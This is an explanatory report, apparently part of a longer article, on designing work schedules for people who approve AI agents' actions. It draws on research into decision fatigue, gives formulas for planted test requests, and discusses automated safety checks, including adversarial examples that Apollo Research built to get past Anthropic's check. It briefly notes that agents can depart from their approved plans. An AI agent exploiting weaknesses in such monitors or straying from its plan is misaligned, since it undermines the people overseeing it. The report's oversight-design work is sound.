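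Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier answer and leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals took less time than favourable rulings (5.2 minutes against 7.4) and had shorter written verdicts. For someone approving an agent's actions, the easier answer would be "yes". The number of cases heard predicted the rulings better than the time elapsed, but the two were closely correlated (0.72), so their effects are hard to separate. The breaks also combined food with rest, so the effect of rest alone would be unclear even if the fatigue explanation were right.

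Critics first questioned the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so favourable rulings would decline even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

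Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that scheduling could produce a similar pattern. He simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that would run past the planned break. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left, 12 percent of them would still fit, compared with 46 percent of unfavourable ones. If 36 percent of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, about 13 percent of those that fit will receive one. The long cases move to the start of the next session, so the judge appears more lenient after the break.

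The simulation assumes that judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues maintained that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Without that assumption, the simulated decline was only about 15 percent, and it arose partly because the original analysis had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. The simulation therefore shows that scheduling could explain much of the pattern, but not that it did.

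*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system. Favourable rulings fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent within a session, a smaller drop than in the first study. The decline did not depend on whether a lawyer was present, and the researchers found little sign that judges' efforts to keep to a planned session length were the main cause. This strengthens the evidence that the order of cases affects rulings. But two of the four authors had worked on the original study, and judges still chose when to take breaks.

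*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a larger American study, found a much smaller effect in about 96,000 decisions by 41 judges on whether to release people before trial. Judges released more people at the start of a shift, but mostly because the mix of cases changed during the day. Adjusted for this, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before lunch and dinner and did not change after the meal. These courts had scheduled meal breaks of an hour or more, so judges had less freedom to fit a break around a difficult case.

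Similar doubts apply outside the courts. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of the effect in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They point out that most of the supporting evidence comes from studies that looked for patterns in past records without registering their analysis in advance.

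A log of approvals could be misleading in the same ways. An agent might mostly read files early in a task and send code to a shared server near the end, so the risk of its requests would change over time. Approvers may take breaks between tasks, so that the first requests after a break belong to a new task. They might also put off a complicated request until after lunch and then refuse it, which would make it look as if the break had made them more careful. To measure the effect of a break, the employer needs to assign breaks at random and plant dangerous commands at random points before and after them.

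## Drawing up and checking a schedule for approvers

Nobody has tested a work schedule on people who approve an agent's actions, so a manager has to adapt schedules from other jobs, use judgement to fill the gaps and check the result with planted requests. The steps below suit someone who answers requests from several agents for much of the day. A programmer who supervises a single agent can use the same session limits but rarely needs anyone to take over.

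| Step | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure refusals of planted requests by position in the session | One planted request in 50 | Evidence from airports, where about one image in 45 was a test |
| 2. Cap the session | 50 requests or 20 minutes, whichever comes first | Minutes: evidence from airports. Requests: inference from one study of approvers |
| 3. Set the break | 10 minutes | Evidence from laboratory watches |
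| 4. Choose the second task | Active work that has little in common with reading requests | Evidence from short laboratory interruptions. The choice of task for approvers is inference |
| 5. Set the shift | Time to sleep beforehand, and a daily quota of requests | Hours: evidence from sleep research. Quota: inference |
| 6. Measure again | Some sessions with a break before them and some without, chosen at random | Standard experimental method |

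### Measuring refusals before changing anything

A planted request shows the approver a dangerous command that the computer will not run, as in Anthropic's study. In live work it replaces a real request, so the software has to show the real one afterwards and record both decisions.

European bodies differ on whether to plant errors in live work. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends deliberate errors to test whether people trust a system too much. It restricts them to test environments because a false output in live use could lead to a real mistake. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, is more permissive. It recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as they don't impair the operator's performance or affect individuals.

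A command that cannot run largely addresses the Spanish agency's concern. A false decision about a real person's benefits would be harder to contain, so a site that handles such decisions should test on a copy of the system. Approvers may be more careful on the copy than in their daily work, so the hit rate measured there is probably higher than their usual one.

The manager should first measure current sessions by planting requests at random positions, at the same rate throughout. For each planted request, the log should record how many requests the person had answered and how many minutes had passed since the last break. People work at different speeds, so with enough data the manager can tell whether the number of requests or the time matters more. Someone should also check a sample of the real requests that approvers refuse, to count the false alarms.

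The number of planted requests needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. For hit rates of 17 and 5 percent, n is 103, so about 100 planted requests in each period are enough.

If one request in 50 is planted, an approver who works without a break meets only one planted request a day among the first 50, so ten approvers would need ten working days to reach 100. The manager should not speed this up by planting requests more often early in the session than late, because the higher prevalence would inflate the early hit rate.

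### Setting the session, the break, the second task and the shift

The cap of 50 requests comes from Anthropic's figures, which compare refusals early in a session with refusals after 50 or more prompts. The figures don't show where between those points refusals begin to fall, so a site's own data may justify a lower cap. The 20-minute cap comes from airport screening, where detection fell in longer sessions when images arrived quickly.

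An approver needs a cap on time as well as on requests because some requests take much longer to judge than others. A cap on requests alone also rewards rushing, since a person who clicks through 50 in five minutes gets an early break. Anyone who reaches the request cap early should move to the second task until the break is due.

The starting break is ten minutes, as for the Army trainees, and the approver should receive no requests from any agent during it.

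Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose enforced breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents. For breaks, they cite Helton and Russell's experiment, in which students rested for under two minutes. For rotation, they cite a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. For shifts, they cite US limits on flight and duty time for airline crews.

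None of this evidence comes from approvers. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment, and they don't say how long a session or a break should be. But they give a good reason to make breaks compulsory, which is that a scheduled break happens even when the person's judgement has already declined. The 18-week airport trial supports this, because screeners who could stop whenever they liked did not stop sooner in busy sessions.

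As noted earlier, the second task should have little in common with the first and should not be another monitoring task. Reviewing a colleague's code or watching a page of security alerts would be a poor choice for an approver. Calling customers or setting up equipment would be better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between work with an AI system and the same work without it. Writing code unaided would help programmers keep the skill they need to judge commands, but it involves much of the same reading and reasoning as approving them, so it may restore less attention than rest.

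The limits on hours need the least adaptation, since sleep loss impairs people in many kinds of work. The daily quota is more of a guess. It can be set by timing careful approvers and working out how many requests fit into the sessions of one shift. If a request takes 24 seconds, an approver can handle 600 in a six-hour period with 20-minute sessions and 10-minute breaks. The quota also needs a minimum working time, as in cytology.

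### What European rules require

No number in this schedule comes from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, sets no limit on an overseer's hours, time between breaks or number of decisions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately.

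Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to every coding agent. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that a separate provision makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. An employer could reasonably treat rest as part of that support, but the provision doesn't set a schedule.

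The available guidance adds no binding limit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidelines on the duties are still to come. The Spanish guideline is not legally binding and sets no hours or breaks either. A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

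The EDPS checklist comes closest to a schedule. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also recommends that operators do no other work while overseeing a system. The EDPS wrote this voluntary checklist for EU institutions, and it gives no figures for these measures. Labour law on working time and breaks still covers approvers, as it does other employees.

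### A day with 480 requests

Suppose an approver answers 480 requests a day at 24 seconds each, so 50 requests take 20 minutes. Suppose also that the approver catches 17 percent of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5 percent after that. The two percentages come from Anthropic and compare different testers, but this example treats them as a decline within one person.

If the approver works through all 480 without a break, the average hit rate is

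(50 × 17% + 430 × 5%) ÷ 480 = 6.3%.

A break after every 50 requests divides the day into ten sessions. If each break restores everything, every session starts afresh and the hit rate is 17 percent all day. If each break restores half of the 12 points lost, the first session runs at 17 percent and the others at 11. The average is then

(50 × 17% + 430 × 11%) ÷ 480 = 11.6%.

The work itself takes 192 minutes and the nine breaks take 90, for a total of 4 hours and 42 minutes. One person can do this within an ordinary shift if the agents can wait up to ten minutes for an answer. If someone must always be available, the employer needs more staff:

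people per post = (work time + break time) ÷ work time.

A schedule of 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off needs 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5, people per post, so ten posts need 15 people. Shortening the break to five minutes would reduce the requirement to 1.25 people per post. Keeping the 10-minute break but adding a two-minute handover with both people present would raise it to 1.6. These figures don't include cover for lunch, holidays or sick leave.

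Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, so that the approver sees 48 dangerous requests in 100 working days. Without breaks, the approver catches three of them. Breaks that restore half of the loss raise this to between five and six, and breaks that restore all of it raise it to eight. In the best case, then, 150 hours of rest prevent five dangerous approvals, or about 30 hours for each. That is little time if one approval could destroy a company's production database, but a lot if the worst outcome is a lost draft.

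### Giving the approver fewer requests

Even the perfect schedule leaves 40 of the 48 dangerous requests approved, because a break cannot raise the hit rate above that of a fresh reviewer. Adding a second approver would help more. Two people who each catch 17 percent would together catch about 31 percent if their misses were unrelated, and less if both tend to overlook the same commands. But most of the possible improvement would come from changing which requests reach a person. The EDPS makes the related point that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it.

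Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of sending a tiring reviewer more or fewer requests. The simulation used 125 actions that an agent might take. A guard program gave each one a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the reviewer and let the rest run. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity C. After request number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

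r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)].

Each request beyond the capacity lowered the reviewer's performance by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions at which the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard sends everything |
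|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every request was worse than sending about two-thirds of them, whatever the capacity, because the harmless requests used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. The percentages do not apply to a workplace, because about two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous by Turan's labels, whereas real agents mostly propose harmless ones. Fresh reviewers in the simulation also catch every dangerous action, unlike Anthropic's testers.

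The model also leaves out rest. If a break reset the count after every 25 requests, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action even if the guard sent all 125 requests. The simulation is therefore as much a reason to avoid long unbroken streams of requests as to avoid sending everything. An employer can shorten these streams with breaks, a filter or both.

A filter is useful only if it finds enough of the dangerous requests. Suppose it sends the approver the 50 requests it rates riskiest out of the day's 480 and lets the rest run. The approver catches 17 percent of the dangerous requests among the 50 all day, but never sees the ones the filter let through. The filter beats the unbroken day, with its catch rate of 6.3 percent, only if the 50 include at least 37 percent of the day's dangerous requests (6.3 ÷ 17). To beat breaks that restore half of the loss, they must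 include at least 68 percent.

A filter might do better than this calculation suggests, because the approver's own hit rate could rise. The approver would have several minutes for each request, and dangerous requests would be more common among the 50. Both changes usually help people find targets, but nobody has measured how much they would help approvers.

Approvers can also make fewer decisions by reviewing whole plans. If an average plan covered 20 requests, the approver would judge 24 plans a day and could finish them in a few short sessions. Users already reject plans far more often than single requests, although their reasons may have little to do with danger. However, an agent may depart from its plan, or the plan may omit an important detail. For example, a plan to "clean up old branches" looks harmless if it doesn't mention that the agent will delete them from a shared server. Plan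 review therefore needs software that stops any action outside the plan and sends it to a person.

Reviewing a whole run after it ends has similar problems. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log when it recorded three items added to a shopping cart, though the agent had added only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

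Automated checks have the strongest results so far. Anthropic's check blocked 89.0 percent of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Testers would have added little, since they refused only six of the 116 commands the check let through. Those six would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

The table applies these results to the 48 dangerous requests in 100 working days. The filter in the fourth row is imaginary.

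| Arrangement | Requests the approver judges per day | Dangerous requests stopped | Out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken session | 480 | 6% | 3 |
| Break every 50 requests, half restored | 480 | 12% | 6 |
| Break every 50 requests, fully restored | 480 | 17% | 8 |
| Filter whose 50 requests include 80% of the dangerous ones | 50 | 14% | 7 |
| Automated check alone | 0 | 89% | 43 |
| Automated check, then a person judges all it allows | Nearly 480 | 90% | 43 |

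The 89 percent applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and the check may miss subtler ones more often. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with examples built to defeat it, 12 percent got through at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the comparison with testers, and a check that stops too much work will tempt people to switch it off.

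Despite these doubts, the gap between 17 and 89 percent is so large that an employer should put an automated check first and reserve human review for the requests it cannot settle. Suppose the check wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred. It would stop about five harmless requests a day and a dangerous one roughly every other day. If a person reviewed only the blocked requests, about one in 12 would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and the reviewer would not need an elaborate schedule. A colleague should also audit a random sample of the requests that the check allows, because the dangerous ones it misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

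Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its software also returns to manual approval after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The approver then receives requests one at a time, just when the agent has repeatedly attempted something risky. A rested person should handle these requests, even if that means interrupting the rota.

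### Measuring again and finding out why a schedule fails

Once the schedule is running, the manager should randomly choose which sessions follow a break and which continue without one, then compare hit rates on planted requests. This takes more data than the first measurement because the effect of a break may be smaller than the gap between 17 and 5 percent. Distinguishing a half recovery, from 5 to 11 percent, from no recovery takes about 320 planted requests in each condition. Ten approvers who each answer 480 requests a day, one in 50 of them planted, would answer the 640 needed in about seven working days. Distinguishing half recovery from full recovery takes about 520 in each condition. As in the airport calculations, these figures are minimums.

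If the hit rate after breaks is no higher than without them, the breaks may be useless for this work. But people may also not be following the schedule, and the log can show several ways they depart from it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the agent's actions become more complicated. The second sign is more useful, because people can speed up without missing more problems. An approver who spends four seconds on a request to list files and 30 on a long deletion script is probably reading both, but one who spends four seconds on each probably isn't. If approvers stop taking longer over complicated requests after the employer introduces a quota, the quota is probably too high or they are hurrying to finish it.

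A handover can also leave the new approver without the context that makes a command dangerous. Someone who never saw the instruction to tidy up a local copy has no reason to question a deletion on the server. The manager can test for this by planting some commands that are dangerous in any setting, such as one that erases a disk, and others that are dangerous only in view of the user's instruction. If approvers catch fewer of the second type just after handovers but still catch as many of the first, they are alert but lack context, and more rest won't help. Showing the original instruction beside every request might help, as might changing approvers only between tasks.

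The same loss can affect a person returning from their own break. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found it tiresome to go through the agent's long record when they came back to a run. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. A break at the end of a task avoids this, so the manager may want to let a session run a few requests over its cap to finish the task.

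Some approvers will work during their breaks, answering requests from another agent or from a phone. The first sign is a restored share near zero, and the proof is an approval logged under the person's name during the break, so the log must cover every agent and device the person uses. A backlog can cause a similar problem without anyone breaking the rules. If requests arrive once a minute and nobody covers the post during a ten-minute break, ten are waiting when the approver returns, and the person may rush through them. Hits are then low in the first few minutes after the break and recover later. Covering the post or releasing the backlog gradually would solve this.

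Approvers can escape the schedule by telling the software to stop asking for approval. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Such rules make the approver's results look better, because they leave fewer requests, shorter sessions and perhaps a higher hit rate on the requests that remain. The manager should therefore compare the number of requests with the number of actions the agents took. If requests fall by half while the agents do as much as before, someone has probably changed the rules.

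Approvers can learn to recognise planted requests, because the same command may appear too often or refer to a folder that doesn't exist. The hit rate then rises from month to month although approvers are no better at spotting real danger. Comparing refusal rates for old and new planted requests reveals this. If approvers refuse 40 percent of the old ones and 17 percent of new ones that are equally dangerous, the difference is due to recognition. About 60 of each are enough to detect a difference this large. Someone outside the team should regularly write a new set, modelled on commands that agents have actually proposed.

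Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to improve their score. Approvers who fear for their jobs may refuse anything unusual, which raises their hit rate but also blocks useful work. A manager can reduce this risk by using the results to adjust the schedule and reporting them for the team as a whole. If one person's hit rate is much lower than the others', training or a different job is a better response than a longer break.
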